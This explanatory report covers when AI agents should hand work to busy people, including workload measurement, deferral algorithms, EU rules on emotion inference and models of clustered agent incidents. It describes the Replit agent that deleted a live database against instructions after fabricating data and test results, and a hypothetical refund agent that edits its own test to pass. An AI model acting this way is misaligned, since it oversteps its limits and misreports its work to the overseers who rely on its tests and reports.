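It isn't clear that people reviewed badly because they had too much to review. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes (known as reverts) stayed flat or declined. If rushed reviews had let through a lot of bad code, reverts should have risen. An approval without a comment isn't necessarily careless either, since a reviewer may read the code closely and find nothing wrong.

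These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out a slow one, because a developer has to notice a fault before reverting the change and may prefer to patch it. Bug fixes per developer rose to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones from AI. They also describe the company as unusually well suited to AI, with many new code repositories and no limits on tool spending. A company with older code might have had more trouble.

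Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79.0% of merged pull requests by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Among contributors it classes as fleet operators, a name that suggests many agents per person, the share of pull requests with a human review fell below 30%. But that share was only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written code. In repositories that stayed active throughout, it fell only to about 40%, so some of the apparent decline comes from changes in which projects are in the data.

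### Does poor review come back as more work?

In the refund example, the agent's later work takes longer to review because it builds on the approved mistake. A study by He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also drew about 9% more comments. But they needed no more rounds of revision, which doesn't suggest that reviewers were sending back more faulty work. The 20% is elapsed time, so much of it may have been spent waiting. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests instead merged faster on average than human ones, perhaps because their changes were narrower.

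He and colleagues came closer to testing the loop by looking at what authors did in the week after a merge. AI-written pull requests were 5.3 percentage points more likely than others to be followed by a bug fix from the same author. New features from the same author also became more common, by almost as much. Errors that reviewers had missed would not explain the increase in new features, so these authors were mostly just busier. The two increases differed by an estimated 0.3 points, which is well within what chance could produce.

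This is evidence against the loop, at least at that company and over a week or two. The study would miss the refund error if the error surfaced a month later or a colleague fixed it. The researchers also had no record of which files each fix changed, so they couldn't trace a fix to the code that made it necessary.

Better evidence supports a simpler link, in which removing one kind of load adds another. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. These customers may have been more productive to begin with, but if auto mode causes even part of the increase, it saves people from approving commands and gives them more code to review. The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has their pull requests ready for review by morning. This is convenient, but the work arrives in a batch, which caused problems for the remote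 assistants in the earlier queue.

Nobody has yet traced a hurried approval through an agent's context to the extra review it caused. That would take a record of how many requests the person had recently answered, how full the context window was, and which later changes depended on the approved action. Anthropic could presumably collect much of this for users who allow it, since the permission requests and the context both pass through its product. Its published figures show how approvals change with the number of earlier requests, but not with the state of the context.

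## Can the load on each side be measured well enough to act on?

To hold back a question when its user is overloaded, a coding agent needs a measure of that particular person's current load, preferably within seconds. Many measures of human load, however, come from experiments that compare cockpits or control rooms, where results can arrive an hour later without harm.

| Measure | What it records | How quickly | What else changes it | Across people and tasks |
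|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX questionnaire | Ratings of six aspects of a task | After the task | Mood, dislike of the task, rating habits | Separates easy tasks from hard ones, but has no common cut-off |
| Second task | Delays and misses on a simple extra task | Seconds to minutes | Practice, and how much the person cares about it | Needs a baseline for each person |
| Eyes and pupils | Gaze, eyelid closure, pupil size | Seconds | Light, for pupil size | Pupil size needs steady light |
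| Heart-rate variability | Variation in the time between heartbeats | About a minute | Exercise, caffeine, emotion | Very uneven between people |
| EEG | Electrical activity at the scalp | About a second | Movement, differences between brains | Much less accurate for new people |
| Work records | Queue length, response time | Immediately | Difficulty of requests, work outside the system | Comparable within one job, less so between jobs |

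### Questionnaires

NASA's Ames Research Center created the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) for aviation, and it is now the most widely used workload questionnaire. People rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task, their own performance, their effort and their frustration, each from 0 to 100. In the original version, they also compare the six scales in pairs to determine how much each one counts. *Bringing usability testing to the front lines* explains that researchers now more often take a plain average because it saves time.

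The scores rise with difficulty. *Neuroergonomics* describes an experiment with 174 students in which scores rose when a puzzle went from three disks to four, and again when it went to five. But a single score is hard to interpret. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* reviewed 19 articles on a simulation in which people do several cockpit-like tasks at once. Scores averaged 25.3 for easy versions (range 10 to 56) and 62.8 for hard ones (range 45 to 77), so a score of 50 could come from either.

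Timing is the bigger problem. In the hazard-monitoring experiment by Wang and colleagues, participants filled in the questionnaire after each of 18 short trials, which is reasonable in a laboratory. Six questions in the middle of a dispatcher's phone call would add to the load they were supposed to measure. A company can use NASA-TLX to find out whether a new screen has made shifts harder, but an agent can't use it to decide whether to send a question now.

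### Second tasks, eyes and pupils

A second task can help measure a person's load. For example, she might press a button whenever a buzzer sounds while she does her main job. Slow or missed presses suggest that she has little capacity left for a surprise, and a handoff requires that capacity. However, responding to the buzzer also uses some of it.

Driver monitoring usually uses a camera to track where the driver is looking and how long her eyelids stay closed. It can detect within seconds that she is reading her phone or falling asleep. It is worse at detecting that she is doing sums in her head with her eyes on the road.

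Pupil size might help measure the person's load, because pupils widen with mental effort. *RTMS* (2026), which describes a system for teaching students to debug code, cites findings that pupils follow changes in difficulty within seconds and that unusually wide pupils can predict later errors. But pupils also respond to light. In *Augmenting Human Performance with an XR Agent Learning from Online Behavior* (2026), researchers planned to measure pupils during a space-shooting game but gave up because the explosions and moving backgrounds changed the brightness too much. Pupils also took between half a second and two seconds to respond, too long to tell which of several quickly viewed objects had caused the change.

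The same researchers thought pupil size could still work when people are reading documents, where brightness is steadier. If so, it would suit a programmer reviewing code better than a driver passing street lamps at night. *Predicting Individual Differences in Lipreading From Eye-Tracking and Pupillometry* (2026) interprets pupil size as effort only under controlled light. It also leaves open whether its results would hold with another eye tracker, so equipment may matter too.

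### How well do detectors work on new people?

A load detector learns from recordings of people whose load the researchers controlled. If the test uses the same people, the detector can score well by picking up their individual quirks. A fairer test is to train it on everyone except one person, test it on that person, and repeat this for each participant.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoGIB-Workload*, ran both kinds of test on 13 methods for reading load from EEG. Their own method was the most accurate throughout, with these results:

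| What the detector had to distinguish | People | Accuracy, same people | Accuracy, new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest from multitasking | 48 | 96% | 81% |
| Rest from mental arithmetic | 36 | 87.5% | 75% |
| Five levels of load in simulated air traffic control | 8 | 82% | 29% |

Random guessing among five levels would be right about 20% of the time, so 29% accuracy is close to useless. The researchers cite earlier findings that connections between brain regions are often more alike in one person doing two different tasks than in two people doing the same task. Eight controllers is also a very small sample.

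The first two tests were also easy because they used rest as the low-load condition. A remote assistant is never at rest in that sense while working, so the fleet needs a measure that distinguishes being busy from being too busy. Only the controllers' test came close to testing that distinction.

Other recent EEG studies are more preliminary. *Single-Channel EEG-Based Cognitive Load Assessment in Online Learning* (2026) reports accuracy only for people whose data the model was trained on, and acknowledges that this is optimistic. *Cognitive Load Estimation Using Brain Foundation Models* (2026) tested its models on new people, but drew them from a group of five.

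In *Synheart Capacity*, Debele, Ademtew and Goytom (2026) tested their company's detector on 21 people doing office tasks. Each estimate uses 60 seconds of data on heartbeat timing and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. For new people, the detector distinguished high from low stress with 70% accuracy and high from low effort with 72%, where guessing would give 50%. But accuracy for effort ranged from 35% for one person to 99% for another, and an employer could not know in advance how accurate the detector would be for a new employee.

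Even the 70% figure may overstate how well the detector recognises stress. The researchers labelled the condition with interruptions as stressful, so the detector was scored as correct whenever it classified people in that condition as stressed. Yet people rated their own stress only slightly higher with interruptions than without. Of the 25 people in the original dataset, 15 reported high effort and low stress while they were being interrupted. The detector may therefore have learned to recognise interruptions, which a computer can record without a wristband.

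The higher figures for familiar people suggest that calibrating a detector for each employee should help. Conklin and colleagues cite laboratory accuracy above 90% from body-worn and eye-tracking sensors combined, but they rejected such sensors for submarine crews, partly because someone would have to recalibrate them at every change of watch.

### When reported load and performance move apart

These measures don't always rise and fall together. When reported load and performance diverge, researchers call it dissociation. For example, the newspaper readers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator took over more slowly, although their workload scores looked about right.

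In an invented case, a remote assistant works three shifts, during which a buzzer sounds now and then as a second task.

| Shift | Requests per hour | NASA-TLX | Delay in answering the buzzer | Wrong answers per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 | 35 | 0.4 seconds | 2 |
| Tuesday | 60 | 65 | 0.9 seconds | 2 |
| Wednesday | 60 | 45 | 0.5 seconds | 8 |

On Tuesday she tries harder and makes no more mistakes than on Monday. A manager who looked only at mistakes would conclude that she could handle 60 requests an hour, but she has hardly any capacity left for an emergency. On Wednesday she stops checking the map before she answers. The job feels easier and she has attention to spare for the buzzer, but she is wrong four times as often. A system that relied on her rating or her response to the buzzer would send her more work.

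The measures all work here. Her rating reflects how the work feels and the buzzer reflects her spare capacity, but neither shows that she has lowered her standards. Someone has to check a sample of her answers to detect that.

### Why most alarms from a good detector can be false

Suppose an assistant is overloaded 5% of the time, and a detector flags 90% of her overloaded minutes (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm in 90% of the others (its specificity). That is better than any of the results above for new people. In 1,000 minutes of work, she is overloaded for 50, and the detector catches 45 of them. It also raises 95 false alarms in the other 950.

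share of alarms that are correct = 45 ÷ (45 + 95) ≈ 32%

If sensitivity and specificity were both 70%, roughly the level of the heart-rate detector, only 11% of the alarms would be correct. The absence of an alarm is more reliable. When the better detector raises no alarm, she is not overloaded 99.4% of the time, although assuming that she is never overloaded would already be right 95% of the time.

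The result depends heavily on how common overload is. If a blackout kept her overloaded half the time, 90% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A designer could also require two alarms in a row. If the detector's errors were independent, this would raise the share of correct alarms on an ordinary day to 81%, but the detector would miss 19% of overloaded minutes instead of 10%. The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because a bright screen or a strong coffee that causes one error will probably cause another a minute later.

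Whether 32% is good enough depends on what the software does after an alarm. Delaying a minor question by two minutes does little harm, even if most of the delays are unnecessary. Redirecting work is riskier. In a team of forty, two people would be overloaded at a typical moment, and the detector would flag on average 1.8 of them along with 3.8 people who were not overloaded. If the software stopped sending requests to everyone flagged, the team would lose 14% of its capacity and the others would have more to do, which could start the cascade that redirecting was meant to prevent.

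When a person has to read the alarms, frequent false ones can also slow the response to real ones. Conklin and colleagues cite studies that measured this slowing, as well as hospital research in which 85% to 99.4% of alarms were invalid.

### What engineers can observe in an AI

AI load is easier to record because the software can log it instantly without taking anyone's attention, but interpreting the numbers is harder.

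| Indicator | What it records | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Context in use | How full the context window is | A nearly empty window can still contain a wrong fact |
| Repeated failed actions | The same command or search failing again | The cause may be a broken network |
| Recent errors | Failed tests, blocked actions, corrections by people | It omits errors that nobody has noticed |
| Calibrated confidence | The AI's estimated chance of being right, adjusted to fit past results | Current tasks may differ from past ones |
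| Remaining control authority | How much more steering, braking or roll control the automation can apply | It doesn't cover hazards that the sensors have missed |

Remaining control authority is the easiest measure to act on because its limit is known. If a lane-keeping system is using 90% of its permitted steering force and that share is rising by two percentage points per second, it will reach its limit in about five seconds. On China Airlines 006, software could have given an early warning in the same way, using the position of the control wheel.

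Engineers know the size of an agent's context window, but not the point at which that particular agent's accuracy starts to fall. They can look for that point by giving copies of the agent the same task with increasing amounts of irrelevant text. This is an advantage over measuring human load, because a dispatcher can't work the same morning repeatedly.

Counts of failures are cruder but practical. Claude Code, for example, returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row. But an agent may make a serious mistake without failing at anything. After the refund agent changed its test, the test passed, so a count of recent errors would have fallen just as the problem became harder to find.

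Conklin and colleagues note that the length of the reasoning an AI writes out predicts both how difficult its task is and how long a person will need to review it. They propose using this length to estimate how much effort each review will take before sending it to the operator, but they haven't tested this.

### Why a model's own report needs checking

Asking the AI whether it is struggling is the simplest approach, but the answer may be unreliable because a language model produces it from the same context as its work. If the mechanic's message about van 12 no longer affects the agent's plan, it probably won't affect the agent's report on the plan either. Reading the model's written reasoning may not help. Conklin and colleagues cite several studies in which such reasoning often didn't match the computation that led to the answer.

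A report can still be useful if its accuracy is known. An AI's confidence is calibrated when about 90% of the decisions it rates as 90% likely to be right turn out to be right. Suppose an agent gives 100 decisions that rating and gets 90 right. It made 80 of them with a fairly empty context window and got 76 right (95%), but made the other 20 with a nearly full one and got only 14 right (70%). The agent is overconfident when heavily loaded, but the overall figure doesn't show this. So engineers need to compare confidence with outcomes separately at low and high load.

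Those outcomes must also come from a source the agent can't influence. If the refund agent is allowed to edit its own tests, the results will support its confidence no matter how many customers it underpays. Independent outcomes, such as customer complaints, can take weeks to arrive, and by then the company may be using a newer model that behaves differently.

### Privacy and the EU's rules

Readings that protect a tired assistant from another request could also help her employer decide whom to dismiss, a problem that measuring software mostly doesn't raise. If the detector is wrong more often for some people, they would suffer for its errors. Conklin and colleagues therefore want designers to check that a load model doesn't systematically disadvantage people whose normal capacity differs. Employees might also learn to manipulate the readings to look busy if a low score brought more work.

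Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, which include EEG, heartbeats, eye tracking and typing patterns. It classifies fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion. Employers may therefore use AI to detect fatigue in professional drivers or pilots and suggest a break, provided they also comply with data protection law.

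The guidelines are much stricter about stress and rule out general monitoring of it at work, even on health or safety grounds. An employer may use AI devices to measure anxiety or boredom only if high stress or poor concentration would create a specific danger, as it might for someone handling dangerous chemicals. Even then, the employer may not use the data to assess performance.

Cognitive load falls awkwardly between fatigue and stress. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists AI that monitors the attention of students or teachers as an example of a banned system, which suggests a broad reading of the ban. Yet the European Commission allows an examiner to track a student's gaze, as long as the software doesn't infer emotions. By analogy, a camera that detects a lorry driver looking away from the road is probably legally safer than a wristband that rates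 her stress. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, according to its *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

An employer that relies on the safety exception must also consider whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose. For many handoffs, the work records it already keeps are such a method.

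### When queue data are enough

Queue data work best when all requests pass through one system and take similar amounts of time, as in the invented robotaxi fleet. One minute into the power cut, 80 requests are waiting and a new one will take about a minute to reach an assistant. By then, a heart-rate detector with a 60-second window would have just collected its first full minute of data from the surge. The queue also provides an expected wait, which a car could use when deciding whether to pull over, and requires no data about anyone's body.

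Conklin and colleagues propose extending this approach to the surroundings. On their submarine, software would rate the crew's load as high if the submarine was tracking more than 15 contacts, such as nearby ships, or had manoeuvred at least three times in the past hour. The software would ignore how often the displays change, partly because an attacker might be able to influence that. The thresholds are starting points that still need calibration against how well people review alerts.

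Such records fail when the load comes from something they don't cover. The delivery firm's message queue didn't show that the dispatcher was on the phone. A signal that her line was busy would have been enough for the agent to hold its question, and would cost far less than an EEG headset.

Response times are harder to interpret. If a programmer approves a command within a second, the command may have been obviously safe, or she may not have read it. Her employer could learn more by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that she ought to refuse, as the research firm did in Anthropic's experiment, though each test takes some of her attention.

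An empty queue doesn't show whether an assistant is alert or half asleep at three in the morning. A camera that detects closing eyelids could, and EU rules leave employers freer to monitor fatigue than any other mental or physical state.

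## When should control change hands, given the load on each side?

A handoff to a person is worthwhile when that person, as busy as they are now, is less likely to make a mistake than the AI, and when the difference is large enough to cover the cost of the handoff itself. In other words, the AI should hand over if:

person's expected error + cost of waiting + cost of switching < AI's expected error

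Both errors depend on current load, so an average over quiet and busy hours can give the wrong answer. The terms also need a common unit, which can be the risk of one mistake if every mistake is equally serious. A wait rated at 3% then does as much harm, on average, as a 3% risk of a mistake.

### One busy assistant

Suppose a robotaxi has to decide whether to pass a stopped lorry, and has an 8% risk of getting it wrong. Handing the decision to a human assistant adds a 1% risk of error, because some information gets lost in the handoff.

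| Assistant | Her risk of error | Cost of waiting | Cost of switching | Total | Car alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 2% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 8% |
| Busy | 6% | 3% | 1% | 10% | 8% |

The car should ask the assistant when she is free. When she is busy, she is still a better judge than the car, but the wait and the switch make asking her worse than going ahead. A car that relied on her average record might ask in both cases. The car's own load matters just as much. If heavy rain pushed its sensors close to their limits and raised its risk to 12%, it should ask her even when she is busy.

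The second case calls for a wider comparison, because an 8% risk may be too high even though it is lower than 10%. Another assistant, who is free but new to the city, might have a 4% risk, plus 1% for the wait and 1% for the switch, for a total of 6%. Pulling over might carry a 5% risk beside an empty kerb and 15% on a tram line. The car should pull over if it is beside the kerb and ask the second assistant if it is on the tram line. If she isn't available either, going ahead at 8% is the least bad choice.

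The rule is incomplete when many cars share the same staff, because each question also delays the cars behind it. If the free assistant's answer makes three other cars wait, and each wait adds 2% to the penalty for asking her, the total penalty is 9% and the car should go ahead without asking.

It also relies on average performance, which Dai and colleagues argue is a weak guide where rare failures do most of the harm. A designer may therefore want a person to approve the deletion of a customer database, even when the queue is long.

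### Adaptive automation

Adaptive automation does more or less of the work depending on the person's state or the demands of the task. It could take over some of the busy assistant's work so that she can answer the question well.

Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, had people control a changing process while monitoring something else. They automated the control task at a low, intermediate or high level for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and compared these arrangements with fully manual and fully automated control. The more time the automation was on, the better people did at monitoring. Low-level automation gave the best performance on the control task. Intermediate levels gave people better awareness of the situation, but this neither improved their performance nor reduced their workload.

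These benefits were not additive, since low-level automation did not perform best when it was on for longest. The automation followed a fixed schedule, so the experiment tested how to share work over time, not whether a system should respond to overload.

In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (2009), operators of several simulated vehicles had to notice changes on a display, among other tasks. In the adaptive condition, software began to identify targets for operators only when they were missing too many changes. This helped them detect changes and lowered their workload more than leaving the same help on all the time.

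In *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding*, Wilson and Russell (2007) instead used body signals, from which a neural network estimated the load on operators of simulated aircraft. The network triggered help when the load was high, and the operators performed better than they did without help.

These experiments support relieving people at the right moment, provided the system can detect that moment, but they measured load only on the human side. Taking a task from a busy person helps only if the automation would do it better than she would, and that may not be true in a storm that pushes both to their limits.

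### Deferral that respects human capacity

Learning to defer is a machine-learning method in which a model decides some cases itself and passes the others to people who are more likely to be right. Its basic form does not account for how much work those people already have, so if one analyst is better than everyone else at everything, it sends her every case.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, limit how many cases each analyst can receive from a batch, such as one day's cases. Their system estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each case, then searches for the best way to divide the whole batch.

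Assigning a batch of cases as a whole can lead to more correct decisions than sending each case in turn to the best person still available. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one more case. Ana has a 95% chance of being right about the first case and a 90% chance of being right about the second. Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. If the first case goes to Ana because she is better at it, Ben gets the second, and they average 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping the cases raises the average to 1.80.

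The researchers tested the system on synthetic applications for bank accounts, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. One model flagged suspicious applications, and nine simulated analysts and a second model decided what to do with them. In the main setting, wrongly rejecting an honest customer cost about one-seventeenth as much as accepting a fraudster. With the lower of two alert rates, the total cost per 100 cases, counting each accepted fraud as 1, was:

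| Who decided | Cost per 100 cases |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 4.58 |
| Analysts and model, assigned at random | 4.0 |
| The best decision-maker with capacity left | 3.63 |
| The assignment optimised over the whole batch | 3.4 |

Optimising the whole batch was significantly better than the alternatives in five of six scenarios, and the sixth was inconclusive. Alves and colleagues report that it reduced costs by an average of 8.4%, apparently compared with the method that picks the best available decision-maker.

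However, the experiment fixed the share of work in advance, with the model and each analyst getting about a tenth of the cases. It therefore shows who should get which case, but not how many cases the AI should hand over. The analysts were also just as accurate on their last case as on their first. A limit of 50 cases a day caps an analyst's workload, but it doesn't account for mistakes she makes because she is tired by the fortieth case.

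*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person's accuracy as varying with the work they have already done. It also sets a minimum and maximum share of cases for the person. For example, a range of 55% to 65% leaves about 40% to the AI. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) addresses the problem that an employer may not know in advance who is good at what. Its method learns this during the work while keeping each decision-maker within a long-run limit.

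A limit on cases doesn't show how long each case will wait. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, make the queue part of the decision. They cite figures from 2023 in which Facebook had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. Platforms usually send a post to a reviewer if the AI's harm score falls between two fixed thresholds, however long the queue is. Lykouris and Weng's algorithm sends it only if:

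weight × expected harm if the AI decides alone > number of similar posts already waiting

A post with a left-hand side of 12 goes to a reviewer when five similar posts are waiting, but not when twenty are. The number waiting stands for the delay one more post would add for later ones, which the robotaxi's simple rule left out.

In their simulation, an average of 0.6 posts arrived per period. Reviewers could handle 0.45 posts per period for four-fifths of the time and only 0.1 for the rest. The researchers compared their algorithm with five others that ignored the queue, including one that let the AI decide everything and one that sent every post to people. Their algorithm performed close to an ideal benchmark, and the other five did much worse. One of those five used the arrival rates and the reviewers' capacity in each period, so knowing the staffing level did not make up for ignoring the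 queue.

Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers are always right. Their results support holding back a question when the wait is long, but don't cover reviewers who rush and make mistakes because the queue is long. Lykouris and Weng also leave out AI load, which is reasonable for a model that scores each post separately, but not for a coding agent whose context window fills up as it works.

### Limits on demand set in advance

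Air traffic flow management tries to prevent overload. If fog reduces the number of planes an airport can land, flow managers hold flights to it on the ground instead of letting them take off and circle near the airport. They also limit how many flights may enter a block of airspace in an hour, so that its controllers can handle them safely.

Applying this to AI handoffs is an inference. In the earlier power-cut example, forty assistants could answer 1,200 requests in 15 minutes. If every car in the affected area sends one request, the company can avoid a backlog by keeping at most 1,200 cars there instead of 2,400. If each request causes 0.4 others, the limit falls to 720.

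Keeping more than half the fleet off the road all year would be an expensive way to prepare for a rare event. The company could lower the limit when it expects a storm, but it would have no warning of a substation fire. Air traffic managers, by contrast, know about most of the demand hours ahead from flight plans.

The method may suit software agents better, because their user decides when they start. A programmer who can properly review four pull requests in an afternoon could start four agents instead of ten, or stagger them so that they don't all finish at once. The agents would still ask her questions at unpredictable times while they work. The number of agents is also only a rough guide to her load, since one difficult change can take longer to review than three simple ones.

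### Load shedding and fallback

When demand exceeds capacity, someone has to decide which requests will go unanswered. Electricity companies sometimes cut off a few districts to keep the whole grid from failing. A robotaxi fleet can likewise leave some requests unanswered, provided the cars that sent them have a safe fallback.

Suppose 100 cars need help and the human assistants can answer only 60 in time. Twenty cars are blocking an ambulance route, and each of their requests has a 15% risk of causing harm if unanswered. The other 80 can pull over, which reduces the risk to 2% each. If the assistants answer in order of arrival, and the urgent cars are spread evenly through the queue, 8 urgent and 32 minor requests go unanswered, for an expected 1.84 cases of harm. With the same amount of work, they could answer the urgent cars first, leaving only 40 minor requests unanswered and reducing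 the expected harm to 0.8 cases.

The company has to agree on these priorities before an emergency, because sorting 100 requests by hand would use up the attention it was meant to save. Dai and colleagues propose that designers tie each safety requirement to a measurable signal, an action chosen in advance and a named person responsible for escalation. For a robotaxi fleet, the signal could be an expected wait of more than two minutes. Cars that can pull over would then do so and withdraw their requests, and the shift manager would decide when to end the measure. The proposal is conceptual, so it isn't evidence that such a plan works under pressure.

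A fallback also has to work without the people who are overloaded. A car that needs permission to pull over has no fallback when nobody can answer. Even a good fallback may only postpone the work, because parked cars eventually have to rejoin traffic. If 500 of them need help with this at once, they create a new surge, so the company should release them gradually.

A coding agent can usually suspend a task with little harm beyond the delay. But if it is halfway through moving customer records to a new database, stopping could be worse than finishing or undoing the move. Its designers can reduce that risk by dividing the work into stages that each end at a safe stopping point.

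### When an agent's mistakes come in clusters

The AI's side of the rule can also change within minutes. A coding agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database in July 2025, even though it had received several instructions that limited what it could change. It had already fabricated data and test results. Yan and colleagues cite this case to argue that a supervisor should treat early incidents as warnings. They also model when a person should take over and when the agent should get control back.

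They distinguish state incidents, in which the agent is wrong about the project, from action incidents, in which it tries something that is impossible or not allowed. In one recorded session, an agent tried to open a script in the wrong place even though an earlier search had found it. Later it reported that a setup step was missing after it had looked at the code that contained it.

The researchers describe such clusters with a Hawkes process, a model that statisticians also use for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Each incident raises the rate of later ones, and the effect fades with time:

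incident rate now = baseline rate + fading effects of past incidents

To test whether the history helps, they compared predictions with and without the second term on data not used to fit the models. One dataset contained coding sessions from five software projects, with 52 incidents in the 78 test sessions. The other contained 9,017 decisions by agents on multi-step tasks, 270 of which were failures.

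Including the history improved the predictions in both datasets. In the coding sessions, it improved predictions of when incidents would happen by 10.0 units of log-likelihood (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6), and the gain rose to 15.3 when the model also predicted the type of incident. In the other dataset, the gain was 4.2 units per 1,000 decisions (1.9 to 7.0). The timing gain in the coding sessions amounts to a likelihood about 21% higher per incident, on average, across the 52 incidents. This is a modest improvement, and a supervisor who relied on the predictions would still often be surprised.

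Yan and colleagues labelled the coding incidents provisionally, and they tried other versions of the model before settling on the larger test set. Hard tasks may also explain some of the clusters.

Their takeover model has two modes. In one, the AI works alone. In the other, a person directs the work with AI help and chooses how much effort to spend on checking. More checking weakens the effect of past incidents. The controller sets how urgently to switch, not the exact moment, and incurs a penalty for each switch. The researchers note that the model doesn't include the immediate override that critical incidents may need. They also assume that the supervisor learns of every incident promptly.

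A learning algorithm then used a simulation to find a good policy. The scores below combine the quality of the project with penalties for risk, work and switching, and a score closer to zero is better.

| Policy | Starting with the AI in control | Starting with the person in control |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best policy with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learned policy with a memory of recent incidents | −93.6 | −94.7 |
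| Learned policy without that memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI in control throughout | −98.1 | – |
| Person in control throughout | – | −96.0 |

When the person started in control, the policy that lacked a memory of recent incidents did worse than never handing over control. So switching can do harm if it responds to the wrong information. The same memory did not help two other learning algorithms, so the benefit may depend on the training method.

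The person's share of control also changed in the expected direction as the assumptions varied. When the AI started in control, the person was in control 0.9% of the time if incidents had half their normal effect on later ones, 46% at the normal strength, and 74% at one and a half times the normal strength. Raising the fixed cost of the person's involvement from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal level cut their share from 76% to 14%. Under normal conditions, this also led to more incidents and a worse final result.

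All these policy results come from a simulation that assumes incidents lead to further incidents and that checking reduces them, so it can't test either claim. The simulation also applies a penalty for using the person's time but doesn't model their load, so a simulated person who has been in control for an hour checks as well as one who has just arrived. If the penalty were higher for a busy person, the same policy would probably leave the AI alone more often when everyone was busy, which could be when its mistakes were clustering.

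The model still adds to the simple rule by showing how long a mistake should affect the choice. Suppose the robotaxi's risk jumps from 8% to 14% after a mistake, and the extra 6 points halve every ten minutes. The busy assistant, whose risk is 10%, is then the better choice for about 16 minutes. After that, letting the car go ahead is better again.

### Surprise and oscillation

One objection to switching control according to load is that it can surprise people. An operator may reach for a control that the automation has just taken over, or assume that the automation is still doing a job it has given back.

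A system may also switch a task back and forth. Suppose an assistant's load is 70% with a certain task and 50% without it, and the automation takes the task when her load is above 60% and returns it when her load is below 60%. Each handoff then triggers the next, and she could get the same task ten times in an hour without finishing it.

Separate thresholds for taking and returning the task can stop this if the gap between them is larger than the change in load that the handoff itself causes, which is 20 points here. If the automation took the task above 65% and returned it below 55%, the task would still pass back and forth between it and the assistant. If it returned the task only below 40%, it would keep the task until her other work eased.

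A minimum interval between switches also helps. The drivers in Merat's simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily, so a car that took control back after 20 seconds would put them through a takeover for little benefit. But a minimum interval can also keep the wrong party in control, so it needs an exception for emergencies. Similarly, in the model by Yan and colleagues, a higher penalty for switching led to fewer switches but tended to leave control with whoever had it at the start.

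Afergan (2014), whose test case was route-planning software for uninhabited aircraft, suggests two ways to limit surprise. The system should adapt only when it is highly confident in its estimate of the operator's load, and it should change only the parts of the display that the operator has no reason to watch. This approach would suit a system that holds back minor questions, but it can't make a takeover of the steering unobtrusive, because the driver has to know about it.

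People can also choose the settings themselves. The dispatcher could tell the agent at the start of her shift to hold routine questions while she is on the phone, but to interrupt her for anything involving medicines. She would have time to think about the choice, and she would know what to expect. Asking her to approve each switch would be much worse, because each request would add to the load the switch was meant to reduce. But her settings may become outdated, or she may turn off questions that annoy her, as many Claude Code users did with permission requests.

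### Are fewer handoffs better than better ones?

Some designers would rather avoid most handoffs than try to time them well. Waymo did this when it reduced the number of requests its cars send during a blackout. An AI that doesn't ask can't overload anyone, but it has to make the decision itself.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions. Its risk of error is 1% on 800 of them. The other 200 are harder, and its risk is 12% on 100 of them and 4% on the other 100, for an average of 8%. A person makes mistakes on 2% of the hard decisions if she has enough time, and on 6% if she has to handle all 200.

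| What the AI hands over | Person's errors | AI's errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 hard decisions, to a person with time | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| All 200 hard decisions, to a busy person | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| The 100 riskiest decisions, to a person with time | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 100 of the hard decisions at random, to a person with time | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| Nothing | 0 | 24 | 24 |

If 200 questions overload the person, halving the number prevents mistakes even if the AI chooses badly which ones to drop. If it chooses well, the result is nearly as good as if the person had time for all 200. Removing the remaining handoffs, however, raises total errors from 14 to 24, and the AI makes all 24. These figures leave out waiting and switching. Counting them would make fewer handoffs look somewhat better.

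They also assume that the AI can estimate its own risk. The van agent was certain about van 12, so it would have put that decision among the 800 easy ones. Asking less often would not have made that mistake more likely, but it would have given the dispatcher fewer chances to notice it.

An AI that hands over less may also learn less. In another simulation by Lykouris and Weng, one type of post was harmful 95% of the time, but a simpler version of their algorithm spent all the reviewers' time on another, more uncertain type. No person looked at the first type, so the AI never got the labels it needed to correct its judgement of those posts. The researchers addressed this by sending a few posts to reviewers purely so the AI could learn from them.

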